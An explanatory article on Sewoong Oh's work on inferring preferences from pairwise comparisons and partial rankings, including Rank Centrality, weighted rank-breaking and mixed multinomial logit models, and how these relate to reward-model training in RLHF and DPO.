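# Sewoong Oh on learning from pairwise comparisons and rankings

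## Choice models and the Rank Centrality algorithm

Sewoong Oh is a professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering and works on the foundations of machine learning. Oh taught at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign before moving to Washington in 2019. During that time, Oh and several co-authors studied how to infer people's preferences from comparisons, choices and rankings, and how much data this takes.

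Comparisons are often the only usable record of a preference. A chess result shows who won but not how strong either player is, a purchase shows which of several books a buyer chose, and people tend to be inconsistent when they rate things with numbers. Developers of language models also rely on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these picks to train a reward model that can score any answer, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

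Oh's research on the question has four main parts:

- Rank Centrality, an algorithm for the case where everyone shares one scale of scores. Sahand Negahban, Oh and Devavrat Shah presented it in 2012 in *Iterative Ranking from Pair-wise Comparisons* and published the full version, *Rank Centrality*, in the journal *Operations Research* in 2017.
- A method for splitting rankings into weighted pairs, with Ashish Khetan (2016).
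- A method for populations that contain several types of people, by Oh and Shah (2014), in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*.
- A method for predicting each person's own preferences, with Kiran Thekumparampil and Jiaming Xu (2015).

### The models

All four start from the same description of a noisy choice. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model every item i has a positive score w_i, and item i beats item j with probability

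w_i / (w_i + w_j).

An item with score 4 beats an item with score 2 with probability 2/3, and an item with score 1 with probability 4/5. These probabilities depend only on the ratios between scores, so authors fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to 1.

The Plackett-Luce (PL) model extends the BTL rule to rankings. A person fills the ranking from the top down, each time picking among the remaining items with probability proportional to score. Economists call this choice rule the multinomial logit (MNL) model. If items A, B and C have scores 4, 2 and 1, the ranking A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, about 38 percent. The order of any two items in a PL ranking still follows the BTL model, so A ranks above B with probability 4/(4+2) = 2/3, whatever else is on the list.

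Both models can also be interpreted in terms of utilities, where item i has a true utility of log w_i that people perceive with some error. A person adds an independent random error to each utility and ranks the items by the sums. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, which puts probability exp(−e^(−c)) on values below c, the result is exactly a PL ranking. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, give an equivalent description that helps explain why. Suppose each item i has an alarm clock that rings after a random, exponentially distributed time with mean 1/w_i. The clock of i rings before that of j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after each ring the remaining clocks effectively start again, just as the PL model chooses each next item from those that remain. The negative logarithm of an item's waiting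 time is its utility plus the Gumbel error.

On this reading, disagreement between two people is noise around a truth they share. That is a strong assumption, and the BTL model makes others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 400 items, 399 parameters determine 79,800 probabilities. The model cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

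### The reward-model loss

The usual way to train a reward model is to fit a BTL model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x, and take the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to be

exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

This is the BTL formula with w = exp(r). Dividing top and bottom by the numerator turns it into σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

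The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) consists of the scores under which the observed data are most probable. To find it, one multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make the product largest, or, equivalently, minimises the negative average of the logarithms. With y⁺ for the answer a person preferred and y⁻ for the other one, this gives

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

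the standard reward-model loss. A statistician who rates chess players by maximum likelihood minimises the same expression. The two differ in where the scores come from. The statistician keeps a table with one free number per player. The reward model is a neural network that computes each score from the text, so one comparison also shifts the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

### A random walk towards the winners

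Rank Centrality fills in the table by another route. It takes the scores from a random walk over the items:

1. Draw the comparison graph, in which each item is a point and a line joins two items if the data include a comparison between them.
2. For each line, work out the fraction of the comparisons between i and j that j won.
3. Divide this fraction by d_max, the largest number of opponents that any item has. The result is the probability that a walker at i moves to j in the next step. With the remaining probability the walker stays at i.
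4. Find the share of time that the walker spends at each item in the long run. These shares are the scores.

Rank Centrality can compute the walk's stationary distribution without simulating the walk. It starts from any distribution over the items and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix of transition probabilities until the distribution stops changing.

Take A, B and C again, with scores 4, 2 and 1, and suppose the win fractions match the BTL probabilities exactly. Each item has two opponents, so d_max is 2. B beats A with probability 1/3, and the walker at A therefore moves to B with probability 1/6. A beats B with probability 2/3, which gives 1/3 for the move back. The full table is:

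| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/15 | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/15 |

Suppose the walker is at A with probability 4/7, at B with 2/7 and at C with 1/7. The flow from A to B is 4/7 × 1/6 = 2/21, and the flow from B to A is 2/7 × 1/3, also 2/21. Between A and C both flows are 2/35, and between B and C both are 1/21. This equality is called detailed balance. Because the flows between each pair cancel, the distribution stays the same, and on a connected graph it is the only one that does. The walk settles at 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the true scores divided by their sum.

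The method also uses indirect evidence. If nobody compares A with C, the moves between A and B and between B and C keep their probabilities, the flows still cancel, and the walk still gives A four times the score of C. An item's share of wins, by contrast, depends on which rivals it faces. A wins 11/15 of its comparisons when it faces both B and C and 2/3 when it faces only B, although its score is the same in both cases.

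### How many comparisons it takes

Real win fractions are noisy, and Negahban and colleagues bounded the error that the noise causes. Let b be the ratio of the largest score to the smallest, a measure of the dynamic range. Suppose chance decides which pairs to compare, so that an item has d opponents on average, and each chosen pair meets k times. If d is at least of order log n and kd at least of order b⁵ log n, then with high probability the relative error of the scores is at most

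constant × b^(5/2) × √(log n / (kd)).

The relative error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true scores, divided by the Euclidean norm of the true scores. The total number of comparisons is about nkd/2, so the error goes to zero if the total grows faster than n log n. Halving the bound requires four times as much data. The 2012 version had b³ in place of b^(5/2) and required d to be of order (log n)².

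In the proof, the walk's transition matrix is the noiseless matrix plus an error of order √(log n/(kd)). Each step of the walk adds this error again, but the noiseless walk's convergence to its stationary distribution removes at least a fraction of order 1/b² of the accumulated error. The accumulated error is therefore at most of order b² times the error from one step. Converting between two norms multiplies this bound by another √b.

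Negahban and colleagues also proved that when b is a constant above 1, no method can have a worst-case relative error below a constant times 1/√(kd). Rank Centrality is therefore minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

Under random pairing, about n log n comparisons are necessary because an item that is never compared cannot be placed on the scale. If items have d opponents on average, each has none with probability of roughly e^(−d). With 400 items and an average of three opponents each, about 20 items have no opponent. The expected number falls to one only when d reaches log 400, about 6, which requires some 1,200 pairs. Someone choosing the pairs by hand could connect all 400 items with 399 pairs.

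When the pairs do not come from a lottery, the shape of the graph matters as well. Imagine two chess leagues with thousands of games inside each and a single game between them. The data fix the relative strengths within each league very well, but the exchange rate between the leagues hangs on one result. The spectral gap ξ puts a number on this. Take a walker who ignores the results and moves to a random neighbour at each step. The largest eigenvalue of this walker's table of moves is 1, and ξ is the distance from 1 to the next largest in absolute value. It is close to zero for the two leagues and zero for a graph in two pieces. For an arbitrary connected graph the error bound becomes

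constant × b^(5/2) × (d_max/d_min) × (1/ξ) × √(log n / (k d_max)),

where d_min is the smallest number of opponents. A gap one tenth as large calls for a hundred times as many comparisons. Someone who can choose the pairs should aim for a large gap, and random pairing achieves this with high probability.

These bounds describe how the error scales but are far too loose to predict its size. For 400 items and b = 10, the general theorem requires k × d_max to be above 150 million, but in the simulations it was around 2,000. The evidence that the method works on realistic amounts of data comes from experiments.

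### The experiments

Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items with b = 10 and equal ratios between neighbouring scores. They measured error by counting wrongly ordered pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose scores were far apart, and averaged over 20 runs. Rank Centrality and the MLE had nearly the same error, which fell as 1/√k as k, the number of repeats per pair, increased. Borda count, which scores an item by its share of wins, did worse, as did several older methods that derive scores from a matrix or a random walk. The errors of these methods levelled off, so even unlimited repeats of the same pairs would not have eliminated them.

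One of the older random walks differs from Rank Centrality only in that it divides the win fractions at an item by that item's own number of opponents instead of the common d_max. By the balance condition, each item's long-run share is then proportional to its score times its number of opponents. An item therefore gets a larger share simply by appearing in more pairs, and repeating the comparisons of those pairs does not correct this bias.

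The second test used a *Washington Post* online poll from the winter of 2010–11 that asked readers who had had the worst year in Washington. Readers compared random pairs from a list of 67 political figures and institutions, and the data covered every pair. Because no true ranking exists, Negahban and colleagues ranked the items with each method on the full data, deleted a share of the pairs at random, and measured how far the items moved from that method's original ranking. Items moved less under Rank Centrality, the MLE and one of the older random walks than under Borda count and the other three walks. This test measures stability and gives little evidence of accuracy, since a method that always ranked the items alphabetically would show no movement.

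On results from the 2002 NASCAR season, Rank Centrality ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett, who had each entered one race and done well in it, first and second out of 83 drivers. Adding a few imaginary wins to both sides of every pair corrected this weakness. It moved the two to eleventh and twelfth and put Tony Stewart, who had driven all 36 races, first.

### Rank Centrality against maximum likelihood

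In these experiments the two methods seemed equally accurate, and Rank Centrality ran about ten times faster than a basic implementation of the MLE. Comparable theory for the MLE came in 2014, when Hajek and colleagues analysed rankings in which each person orders a few of the n items. They proved that the MLE succeeds with about n log n item assignments (one assignment is one item shown to one person) if the items are assigned at random. No method can succeed with fewer than order n assignments, however the items are assigned. Splitting the rankings into pairs works nearly as well as the MLE on the full rankings.

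Later work asked a more practical question: how much data does it take to identify the best K items without error? Jang, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, a team that included Oh, found conditions under which Rank Centrality alone reaches the limit. A year later the proofs in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) gave both methods the optimal order of sample size. ("Spectral method" is the general name for algorithms that, like Rank Centrality, take scores from an eigenvector.)

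The order of a sample size leaves out the constant in front, and there the methods part. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, showed that exact identification succeeds when

kdΔ² > 2V × (√log K + √log(n − K))²,

give or take an arbitrarily small margin. Δ is the gap in log-score between the K-th item and the next, and V is a variance that depends on the method and the dynamic range. The MLE has the smallest V that any method can have. The V of Rank Centrality is strictly larger unless all scores are equal, and the difference eventually grows exponentially with the range of log-scores.

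For the top quarter of the items and b = 10, Chen and colleagues' formulas put Rank Centrality at a disadvantage of only about a tenth, which would be hard to see in a plot. The 2017 work also reported a near tie in a simulation, which they attribute to its design. The items had only two distinct scores, close together, which makes the two methods' variances almost equal. When they spread the log-scores of 200 items over a range from 0 to 10, the MLE did better every time, usually by a clear margin. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for squared error in the scores.

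Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, traced Rank Centrality's loss of precision to its equal weighting of all comparisons. The MLE is also the stationary distribution of a random walk, but one that weights each comparison between i and j by 1/(w_i + w_j). These weights depend on the unknown scores, so Fan and colleagues run the spectral method once, compute weights from the result, and run it again. In large samples the two-step version is as precise as the MLE.

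Two papers from October 2026 deal with irregular graphs, where the older guarantees were weak. In *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, Yang and Ma (2026) prove the same bound for both methods. On any sufficiently well-connected graph, the largest error in any item's log-score is at most of order b × (log n)^(3/2) / √λ, where λ is related to the spectral gap and grows with the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons never lower λ, but they can lower ξ by making the graph lopsided. The bound holds even if an adversary sees the first results before choosing which further pairs to compare. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) give a finer guarantee for the MLE, with a separate error bound for each pair of items. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which every comparison is a wire.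 The main part of the bound depends on the resistance between the two items, which is low when many short paths join them.

The MLE now has the better guarantee because its error shrinks at the same rate as plain Rank Centrality's, but with the best possible constant factor. Rank Centrality is still attractive when speed matters and the scores are fairly close together.

### Comparison graphs in language-model data

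Reward-model training already uses the likelihood, but its data do not form the connected graph that these guarantees require. Fang and colleagues list the public dataset HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 human judgments over 320,000 answers. Each answer therefore appears in about one comparison, and no path connects one prompt to another, so the spectral gap is zero. If each answer had its own free score, maximum likelihood would push the winner's score in every pair to infinity. Reward models avoid this by computing all the scores with one network, so judgments on one prompt affect the scores on another. How well that works depends on how the network generalises, which the theorems on score tables do not cover.

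The free scale of the BTL model does carry over from the table, with a separate one for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the predicted choices. They prove that this is harmless for RLHF because the best policy under the usual training objective stays the same.

The theorems apply more directly when the items are the language models themselves. Fang and colleagues count about 136,000 comparisons among 53 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models. The graph of these comparisons is far better connected, and a table of BTL scores is a natural starting point for ranking the models.

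## Turning rankings into weighted pairs, with Ashish Khetan

Rank Centrality takes separate comparisons as input. People often give partial rankings instead, which put some items in order and leave others unordered. A voter may list only the top three of ten candidates, and a viewer's star ratings do not order films with the same number of stars. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, showed how to split such data into weighted pairs so that the estimated scores still approach the true ones as the data grow.

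### Why partial rankings are hard

Under the PL model, the probability of a complete ranking is a product of simple fractions, one for each pick. A partial ranking is compatible with many complete rankings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a person reveals which item is in place p, which items rank above it and which below, but not the order within those two groups. The order of the lower group does not matter, because the probabilities of its possible orders add up to one. For the upper group, the likelihood has to sum the probabilities of (p − 1)! possible orders. For p = 11 that sum has 3,628,800 terms per person, and an algorithm that maximises the likelihood has to recompute the sum every time it adjusts the scores.

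Rank-breaking avoids the sum. In its simplest form, it lists every pair whose order follows from the partial ranking, treats the pairs as independent BTL comparisons, and fits the scores to them. But pairs from one ranking are not independent. If items a, b and c are equally strong, a beats b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/2, so if the comparisons were independent, a would beat both with probability 1/4. In a ranking of the three, a beats both when it comes first, which happens with probability 1/3.

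This dependence alone does not make the estimate wrong. If everyone ranks all the items, the share of people who put i above j still approaches w_i/(w_i + w_j). The estimate goes wrong when the outcome decides which pairs enter the data. Suppose A, B and C have scores 4, 2 and 1, and each person reveals only which item is last. Each answer then yields two pairs, one for each item that beat the last one. Under the PL model, A is last with probability 11/105, B with 30/105 and C with 64/105. The data compare A with B only when one of them is last, so A wins 30 out of 41 of these comparisons instead of two out of three. With unlimited data, the fitted score of A is 2.7 times that of B instead of twice, and 5.8 times that of C instead of four times.

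### Which pairs are safe

In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues introduced rank-breaking for complete rankings in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*. They proved that the estimator is consistent if it uses all the pairs, but not if it uses only neighbouring pairs (first against second, second against third and so on), unless all the scores are equal.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, then found the exact rule for the PL model. An estimator that compares the item in place k with any item below it must compare it with every item below it.

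The rule reflects how the PL model fills a ranking from the top. When i and j are both still available for place k, people pick i and j in the ratio w_i to w_j over many rankings, whichever items went before. This works because the data compare each pick with every item still available. If the data include j only when it comes next, later picks affect which comparisons count, and the ratio shifts.

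### Separators and weights

Khetan and Oh apply this rule to partial rankings by looking for separators. A separator is an item that has at least one item below it and whose order relative to every other item in the set is known.

In their example with six items, a beats b and d, b beats c, both c and d beat e, and e beats f. These facts imply the order of 13 of the 15 possible pairs, leaving open only how d compares with b and c. The separators are a, in place 1, and e, in place 5. Item f is in last place and has nothing below it. The method reduces the data to

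a ≻ {b, c, d} ≻ e ≻ f,

where ≻ means "ranks above" and the braces hold items in unknown order. It then compares each separator with the items below it: a with the other five, and e with f. This keeps 6 of the 13 pairs. Among the pairs it drops are b against c and c against e, although the data settle both.

All comparisons that belong to one separator must have the same weight, but the weight can differ between separators. Khetan and Oh chose

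weight = 1/(set size − place of the separator).

The denominator is the number of items below the separator. In the example, each of a's five comparisons has weight 1/5, and e's single comparison has weight 1. Every separator therefore counts for one unit in total. This is reasonable because all five of a's wins come from a single pick. The scores then minimise

loss = −sum of weight × log σ(θ_s − θ_i)

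over all separators s and all items i below them, where θ is the log-score. Apart from the weights, this is the reward-model loss with a table of scores, and standard software can minimise it quickly.

### The error bound and the price

Let L be the total number of separators in the data of all m people. Khetan and Oh proved that if L is large enough, the root-mean-square error of the log-scores is, with high probability, at most

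C/(αγ) × √(n log n / L),

where C depends only on the dynamic range. The number α is the spectral gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, of a graph that joins two items if the same person saw both. A poorly connected graph has a small α and a large error bound.

The number γ also lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks when someone's last separator is near the bottom of the list. It is the smallest value, over all people, of (1 − place of last separator/set size) raised to a power that grows quickly with the dynamic range. With log-scores between −1 and 1 the power is 13, so a last separator halfway down the list gives a γ of about 1/8,000. Khetan and Oh accepted this loose bound to keep the formula simple. They proved a bound without γ for the case where people rank their top few items.

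In practice, however, data from the bottom of the list cause large errors. In one simulation, each person saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked only the bottom eight of those. About 200 of the strongest items were never compared, and the estimates were good only for the weakest 400. Adding more people barely reduced the overall error. The method did best when the separators were spread at random over the whole list.

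When people reveal only the item in place p and the groups above and below it, each answer has one separator. Khetan and Oh compared their error bound for this case with the smallest error that any unbiased method could achieve. On a well-connected graph, the squared error is larger by at most about a factor of p, ignoring logarithmic factors. With p = 11, rank-breaking might therefore need eleven times as many people, but it avoids the 3.6 million terms for each of them. The number of people needed could be smaller, since the comparison is between an upper bound on the method's error and a lower bound on the error of any unbiased method. Rank-breaking loses accuracy because it ignores that each of the p − 1 items in the upper group beat everything below that group.

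### Simulations and sushi

When people rank their top few items, the likelihood has no factorial sum and the MLE is easy to compute, so this case is a good test of whether splitting rankings into pairs reduces accuracy. In simulations with 1,024 items, the weighted pairs had the same error as the MLE, while pairs with uniform weights did somewhat worse. Hajek and colleagues had already proved that uniform weights lose at most a constant factor in this case.

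Weights matter much more when people see sets of very different sizes. In another simulation, 1,024 people each ranked their top eight of 128 items, and 81,920 people each chose between two items. The second group provided ten of every eleven separators but only about 7 percent of the comparisons, because a first place among 128 items yields 127 comparisons. Uniform weights gave this group almost no influence, and the mean squared error was roughly ten times as large as with Khetan and Oh's weights.

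Khetan and Oh also used a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten types of sushi. They took the PL scores fitted to all the complete rankings as the truth, hid parts of the rankings, and tried to recover the scores. Their method had a smaller error than the 2013 algorithm of Azari Soufiani and colleagues. This test assumes that the PL model is right, so they also measured how well each method's final ranking agreed with the individual rankings. The measure is the Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

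| People | Places used | Weighted pairs | MLE | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | all | 0.291 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| 5,000 | all | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| 5,000 | top 2 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.200 |
| 5,000 | top 5 | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.295 |

Borda count, which uses no model of choice, was at least as good in every row. With the top five places it scored 0.295, against 0.200 for the weighted pairs. Khetan and Oh note that none of the methods is designed to maximise this correlation and call most of the results similar, but the gap in the last row is large. The weighted pairs probably scored lower in part because the PL model fits the sushi data poorly, as Azari Soufiani and colleagues had noted in 2013.

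### Breaking rankings into larger pieces

Some partial rankings have no separators. If a person sorts six items into a top two, a middle three and a bottom one, only the bottom item has a known order relative to all the others, and no item ranks below it. The weighted-pairs method can't use such a ranking. In *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), Khetan and Oh therefore broke rankings into larger pieces, each recording that one group of items beat everything below it. The probability of each piece is again a sum over the possible orders of the winning group, so a group of five needs 120 terms.

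The analyst chooses a number M, and the method uses only winning groups of at most M items. With M = 1, it uses the same separators as before. In a standard case, each person's groups contain one item, then two, then three and so on. The computing time then grows as M! and the error bound shrinks as 1/M. Doubling M therefore allows the same accuracy with a quarter of the people, if the computer can handle the extra terms.

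In a simulation with 256 items, the error fell as M rose from 1 to 5, and for each M it kept falling as more people took part. The error from treating all implied pairs as independent levelled off. But with few people, this all-pairs method could be more accurate, because the extra pairs reduce random error more than they increase bias.

Later work removed most of the need for this trade. Ma, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference*, showed how to compute the likelihood of ordered groups without the factorial sum. In the alarm-clock version of the PL model, a group T ranks above a group B if all the clocks in T ring before the first clock in B. Once the time of that first ring is fixed, the clocks in T are independent and their probabilities simply multiply. Averaging over the time gives

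P(T ≻ B) = ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − u^(w_i/W)) du,

where the product runs over the items i in T and W is the total score of B. For A and B above C, with scores 4, 2 and 1, the integral is 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 64/105, the probability from the last-place example.

A computer can evaluate the integral numerically, with a running time that grows roughly with the cube of the group size. For a group of 20, the cube is 8,000, while 20! is above 10¹⁸. Place-p data consist of ordered groups, so the likelihood that Khetan and Oh wanted to avoid is now practical to compute, and there is little reason to accept an error p times as large. Ma and colleagues suggest using the integral inside the method with larger pieces too, which would make a small M unnecessary.

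The integral does not handle every partial ranking. In the six-item example, it has to treat b, c and d as one unordered group, which loses the fact that b beats c. It still uses 12 of the 13 known pairs, twice as many as the weighted-pair method.

### Rankings of language-model answers

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from rankings. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and trained the reward model with the standard loss, averaged over these pairs.

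Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that estimates from this kind of split converge to the true reward. They assumed that people rank according to the PL model and that the reward is a linear function of known features of the prompt and answer. They also showed that using the likelihood of the full ranking gives estimates that vary less in large samples.

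The difference can be small. If all the answers are equally good and each has its own free score, the variance from splitting is about 6 percent larger for rankings of four answers and 14 percent larger for rankings of nine.

Convergence here is compatible with the inconsistency of rank-breaking because InstructGPT's labellers ranked all the answers they saw. Every pair therefore enters the data whatever the outcome, which satisfies the rule of Azari Soufiani and colleagues. If a labeller only picks the best answer, it is still safe to compare that answer with each of the others. Keeping only the best and worst answers is unsafe, because among answers A, B and C, A can be best and B worst 3.3 times as often as the reverse, even though A's score is only twice B's.

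InstructGPT's average also gives every ranking the same total weight. Khetan and Oh's weights would give a ranking of nine answers a total of 8 and a ranking of four a total of 3, the number of separators in each.

Even a consistent reward estimate can lead to a bad policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed a case with four possible answers in which choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, no matter how many comparisons there are. Answers that rarely appear in the data can get high scores by chance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the estimates solves the problem. The usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model has a similar effect.

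### Training on lists and sets

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Several newer methods extend it to longer lists. In *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the model to match a target distribution over all the candidate answers to a prompt. The target can mix several criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. With this method, Llama 3 8B averaged 63.3 percent accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 58.4 percent with DPO. Qwen2 7B averaged 61.5 percent, compared with 60.5 percent with DPO. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they give only indirect evidence about how well the method captures preferences.

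In *Mult-DPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026) study recommender systems, where a user likes several items but the order among them is unknown, so the data again rank one group above another. They consider that the exact PL likelihood takes too much computation, and replace it with the probability that k random draws, made with replacement and in proportion to score, pick each of the k liked items once. This probability is never larger than the exact one, and is close to it when the other items account for most of the total score.

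The replacement is also biased. If people reveal only that two of A, B and C rank above the third, it would give A a score 1.25 times that of B, even with unlimited data. The true ratio is 2, and splitting into all pairs gives 2.7. The exact likelihood would avoid both errors, and it takes less computation than Zhu, Steck and colleagues assume. In their appendix, they derive the same integral that Ma and colleagues evaluate numerically, but then expand it into 2^k terms.

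In their experiments, Mult-DPO scored higher than a method that sums the BTL loss over all pairs of a liked item and another item. The measure was NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting liked items in the top five. With a model of 3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.137 against 0.115 on film requests from Reddit and 0.075 against 0.067 on MovieLens. On the book site Goodreads they were 0.129 against 0.125, a difference of about one or two standard errors. They tested the exact loss only in a separate experiment on users with at most three liked items, so these results do not show how much accuracy is lost by using the approximation.

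## Separating groups with different preferences, with Devavrat Shah

Rank Centrality and weighted rank-breaking both treat disagreement between people as noise, but a population may contain groups with different preferences. Oh and Shah studied this case with the mixed MNL model, which divides the population into r types. Type a makes up a share q_a of the population and has its own score for every item, and each person chooses by the MNL rule with their type's scores. The analyst sees people's answers but not their types, and tries to recover the shares and all r sets of scores.

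### What comparisons can hide

This is not always possible. Oh and Shah give an example from earlier work by Ammar, Oh, Shah and Voloch, with two populations that each contain two equally common types:

| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d | b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c |
| Population 2 | b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d | a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c |

In both populations, half the people prefer a to b, half prefer c to d, and everyone prefers a and b to c and d. The rankings of any three items also match. For example, both populations split evenly between a ≻ b ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c. If each person ranks only two or three items, no one can tell the populations apart, however much data they collect.

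The two populations differ in which preferences go together. In population 1, the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in population 2 those people prefer d to c. Asking one person about both pairs would show which population that person belongs to.

More generally, one comparison per person reveals only a population average. The share of people who choose i over j is the average of the types' BTL probabilities, weighted by q_a, and many different mixtures can produce the same shares. Oh and Shah's algorithm relies on several answers from the same person, which add information about how preferences are correlated.

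### From correlations to types

The analyst first chooses N pairs of items and asks each person about ℓ of those pairs, picked at random. An answer counts as +1 if the second item of the pair wins and −1 if the first one does. Each type's profile lists its average answer for each of the N pairs. If a type's scores are 4 for the second item and 2 for the first, its average answer is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

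Phase one recovers the profiles and the shares:

1. For every two pairs, average the product of the two answers over the people who answered both. These second moments form an N × N matrix. With enough data, each entry approaches the sum over types of q_a times the product of the type's two average answers.
2. Do the same for every three pairs. This gives the third moments, which form an N × N × N array, or tensor.
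3. Fill in the diagonal of the matrix. An answer multiplied by itself is always 1, so the data do not show these entries directly. The algorithm looks for a matrix of rank r that fits all the other entries.
4. Use the matrix to change coordinates so that the profiles, each multiplied by √q_a, become perpendicular vectors of length one. In these coordinates the tensor is a sum of r terms, one for each type. Decomposing it gives the profiles and the shares.

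In the four-item example, the second moment for the pairs a–b and c–d is +1 in population 1 and −1 in population 2. The third moments are necessary because the matrix only determines the space that the profiles span. Many sets of profiles within that space give the same matrix, but only one set of perpendicular vectors also fits the tensor. Each person therefore has to compare at least three pairs.

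Phase two turns each profile back into win probabilities and runs Rank Centrality on each type separately.

### Conditions and sample size

Oh and Shah's guarantee has three conditions. First, the types must be distinct enough that no type's profile is a combination of the others. This excludes two groups with exactly opposite preferences, because one profile is then −1 times the other. Second, the information about types must be spread across many pairs, since otherwise the algorithm cannot reconstruct the diagonal. Third, the comparison graph must be well connected, as for Rank Centrality.

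If the types are about equally common and their profiles are close to perpendicular, the algorithm needs of the order of

r^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴

people, each answering a fixed number of pairs. The number of types must be far below n^(2/7), which is about 5.5 for 400 items. With two types and 400 items, the formula gives more than 900 billion people before any constant factor, compared with about 2,400 comparisons from the corresponding formula, n log n, for one shared scale. The theorem establishes that a polynomial amount of data is enough, but it is no guide to how much data a real study would need. The main paper reports no experiments that could fill this gap.

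Oh and Shah also work through a case with two equally common types whose scores are random numbers between 1 and 2. If d is the average number of opponents per item, the required number of people is of order

n³ d³ log n / ℓ.

If everyone answers all the chosen pairs, ℓ is about nd/2 and the requirement falls to order n² d² log n. With 400 items and 1,200 pairs, raising the number of answers per person from three to 1,200 cuts the number of people needed by a factor of 400. The total number of answers stays the same, so this helps most when recruiting people is harder than asking them more questions.

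The analysis assumes that a person's answers are independent once the person's type is known. Oh and Shah argue in a footnote that this would effectively hold even if each person drew one complete ranking and read every answer off it, and they cite Luce's axiom that other options do not affect the relative odds of two items.

The alarm-clock version of the PL model shows that this is only partly right. The answers to a–b and c–d are independent because they depend on different clocks, but the answers to a–b and a–c both depend on a's clock, so they are correlated, as in rank-breaking. If all items were equally strong, the second moment for a–b and a–c would be 1/3 instead of 0, which could lead the algorithm to infer a difference between types that doesn't exist. More data would not remove this error, though it affects only about 4/n of the matrix entries, which is 1 percent for 400 items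 but more than a third for ten. The problem does not arise if people judge each pair afresh.

### Which mixtures later work can identify

Later authors asked what is possible without these conditions. Tang's *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (2020) restates a theorem by Chierichetti and colleagues that if two types are equally common, the probabilities of choices from sets of two and three items determine both sets of scores. One choice per person is therefore enough, in principle, to learn the scores.

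This is consistent with the four-item example because the types in that example have fixed rankings, which the MNL model only approaches as the score ratios go to infinity. Suppose instead that each score is ten times the next one down. Then 49.6 percent of population 1 would choose a from {a, b, c}, compared with 49.9 percent of population 2. It takes about 90,000 choices for this gap to be twice its standard error. If each person compares a with b and c with d, 83 percent of population 1 choose either a and c or b and d, compared with 17 percent of population 2. Ten people would usually be enough to tell which population they came from.

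Tang extended the theorem to two types of unequal size. Some of these mixtures are not identifiable, but scores drawn at random from a continuous distribution produce one with probability zero. Tang's algorithm does not require the types to have nearly perpendicular profiles. However, it handles only two types, requires their shares as input, and uses choices from sets that contain all the items or all but one. Its guarantee also depends on a conjecture that two-type mixtures are always identifiable once there are enough items.

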